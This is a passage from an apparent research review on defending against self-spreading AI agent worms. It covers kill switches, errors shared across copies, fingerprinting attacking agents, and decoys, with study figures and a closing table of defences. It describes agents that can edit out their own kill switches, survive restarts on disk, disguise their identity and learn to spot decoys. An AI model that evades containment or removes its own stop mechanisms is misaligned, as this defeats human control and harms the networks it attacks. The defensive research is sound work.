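No study covered here tested whether an agent would keep a kill switch if its instructions told it to. A switch may still be a useful extra precaution, and Guan and colleagues include kill switches, isolation and monitoring in the minimum requirements they propose for such research. But it would be unwise to rely on a switch inside the agent, because a reliable one has to act on something the agent cannot edit, such as its power supply or network connection.

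### Errors that every copy may share

Adaptive agents also have their own flaws. Copies of an AI-driven worm normally use the same model and harness, so they may repeat one another's mistakes, much as every machine infected with the first version of Code Red probed the same addresses.

There is good evidence that agents with the same model or harness share recognisable habits. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that made attacking agents do something revealing before they could get what they wanted. One service required a written explanation, and the researchers compared its wording with samples from known models. Their method picked the right model out of 15 about 90 per cent of the time. In a separate test, it picked the right harness out of four in 92 per cent of runs, using traits such as how long the harness waits before abandoning a command.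 Agents told to give a false name were still identifiable from their writing.

Guan and colleagues' results suggest that copies share weaknesses as well as habits. Their worm succeeded in 44 per cent of all attempts, but its average success rate per machine was above 50 per cent. The overall figure is lower because the worm made many failed attempts on difficult machines. A new copy therefore had less than a 44 per cent chance of succeeding on a machine where others had failed.

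The model also reported weaknesses that did not exist and wasted time on web addresses it had made up. Sometimes it focused on a harmless service and missed the real flaw. In a quarter of the failed break-ins, it identified the right kind of weakness to look for but could not find the faulty component.

Defenders cannot count on an AI agent's errors as they could on Code Red's fixed random-number seed, because a model's answers vary between attempts and an agent can change its plan after a failure. Newer models will also make fewer errors. The need for computing power is a firmer limit for now, especially on household devices.

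Shared flaws can hurt defenders too. Many organisations run the same AI agent on laptops, servers and cloud accounts. Matsuoka warns that one hidden instruction could make all the copies fail together, which would defeat safety plans that assume they fail separately.

### Decoys for AI attackers

Decoys are fake pages, passwords or machines that legitimate users have no reason to touch. Like an exit check, they exploit something the attacker does not know, but defenders can change them during an attack. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how well decoys protect real targets. In *Perry* (2025), a framework for testing decoys, an attacker driven by Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to steal data from a network. *AgentTrap* (2026) placed false endpoints beside a real, vulnerable one and gave the attacker misleading feedback. Roh and colleagues conducted one of the other two studies, and Ghifiardi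 conducted the other.

| Study | Attacker | Successful attacks without decoys | Successful attacks with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Perry* | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 in each of three set-ups |
| *AgentTrap* | Several agents | 95.8 per cent | 79.2 per cent |
| Roh and colleagues, 40 tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 | 5 |
| Roh and colleagues, same 40 tasks | ARTEX | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
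| Roh and colleagues, 20 new tasks | ARTEX | 15 | 0 |
| Ghifiardi | Small Qwen model | 20 of 20 with a leak open, 0 of 20 with it closed | 0 of 20 with the leak closed |

The result in *Perry* could be chance, because two successes placed at random among the 40 runs would both land in the ten without decoys about 6 per cent of the time. The finding that about 90 per cent of the attacker's commands went to decoys is clearer. The figures for *AgentTrap* come from Roh and colleagues' summary, and *AgentTrap* itself lists many more repeated runs among its next steps. Roh and colleagues also cite AgentSnare, a system that lured attackers into a fake machine and prevented every real break-in on 15 tasks.

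Roh and colleagues' design goes further by moving the attacker away from the real target. Before an attack, an AI model reads the source code of a web application, plans decoys and predicts which parts an attacker will try. This preparation typically cost a little over $2 per application and took 7 to 16 minutes. Ordinary software then monitors each visitor. After touching a decoy or attacking one of the predicted parts, a visitor can reach only an isolated copy of the application.

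ARTEX is attack software that criminals and spies began using within weeks of its release in July 2026. The defence typically identified it after five or six requests, in under half a minute. ARTEX then broke into the isolated copy of the application in 26 of the 60 tasks, but it never broke into the real application.

Unlike a patch for a known flaw, the defence could work even when the flaw had not been identified. In the first set of tasks, the plan named the vulnerable part in only 22 of 39 applications. In six of the other 17, ARTEX had broken in when there was no defence, but with the defence in place it revealed itself elsewhere before reaching the flaw.

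The study did not compare decoys with blocking the attacker, and Ghifiardi's results suggest that this comparison matters. In Ghifiardi's test, closing a leak that exposed a real key stopped all the thefts. Putting a fake key in its place prevented no additional thefts, but it let the defender identify and cut off the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions. The two studies cover different situations, because Ghifiardi's defender knew about the leak and could close it. Fixing known weaknesses should therefore come first, and decoys can then help detect attackers who use unknown ones.

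A decoy's position also matters. In two earlier sessions, one of Ghifiardi's agents found the real leaked key and never looked at the decoys beside it. The fake key worked better because it was where the agent expected the real one. But it also caught a legitimate AI agent, which used the fake key even though it already had the right one. Organisations that use AI agents for ordinary work would need to make blocks triggered by decoys easy to reverse. In Roh and colleagues' tests, a harmless program that followed links never ended up on the isolated copy, but it did not log in or upload files as real users do.

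False information can mislead attackers as well as expose them. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs. In five of those 30, it labelled another item a decoy in the same report. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. A trap that fools one model may therefore fail against another, so it helps defenders to identify the model first. If the copies of a worm shared what they found, one false password could mislead many of them, though nobody has tested this.

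All these experiments tested attacks on a service or a small network, and none involved a worm. Catching one copy of a worm would leave the others running. Roh and colleagues' software also did not have to work out which requests came from the same attacker. Decoys may become less effective too, since Pasquini and colleagues cite work in which agents learned to recognise them.

### The defences compared

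| Defence | What it assumes | Likely fate against adaptive agents | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering an exit check | Copies cannot remove the check | Much weaker, unless it stops all copies at once | Experimental, but only a few occasions |
| Noticing overload | Copies cannot limit the load they cause | Less reliable, though AI models create load and traffic of their own | Mostly argued |
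| Moving a fixed target | Copies cannot find the new address | Fails if the target stays public | Argued only |
| Restarting machines | The copy is only in memory and no other copy returns | Still erases memory, but copies may survive on disk or return | Certain for the erasure; two runs for survival on disk |
| Filtering one port | Every copy uses the same route | Much weaker | Argued from the design of one test network |
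| Patching one hole | The worm has no other way in | Much weaker, except against a worm that depends on one rare exploit | Experimental for the use of many weaknesses; no test of patching |
| Isolation | Copies cannot control the barrier | Remains | One laboratory's containment |
| Segmentation | Few routes connect the sections | Remains | Argued and modelled |
| Revoking credentials | The worm does not control the system that checks them | Remains, but each copy must be found | Small experiments |
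| Broad patching | Owners act in time | Remains, but slow | Past outbreaks and a small survey |
| Cutting power | Defenders can reach the machines and manage without them | Remains, but hard to use on scattered devices | Certain for one machine; argued for an outbreak |
| Deliberate kill switch | Every copy keeps the switch | Unreliable inside an agent that can edit its code | Argued from a few observed edits |
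| Decoys | Agents touch fake items before they reach real ones | Useful for detection, perhaps less so over time | Several experiments, none with a worm |
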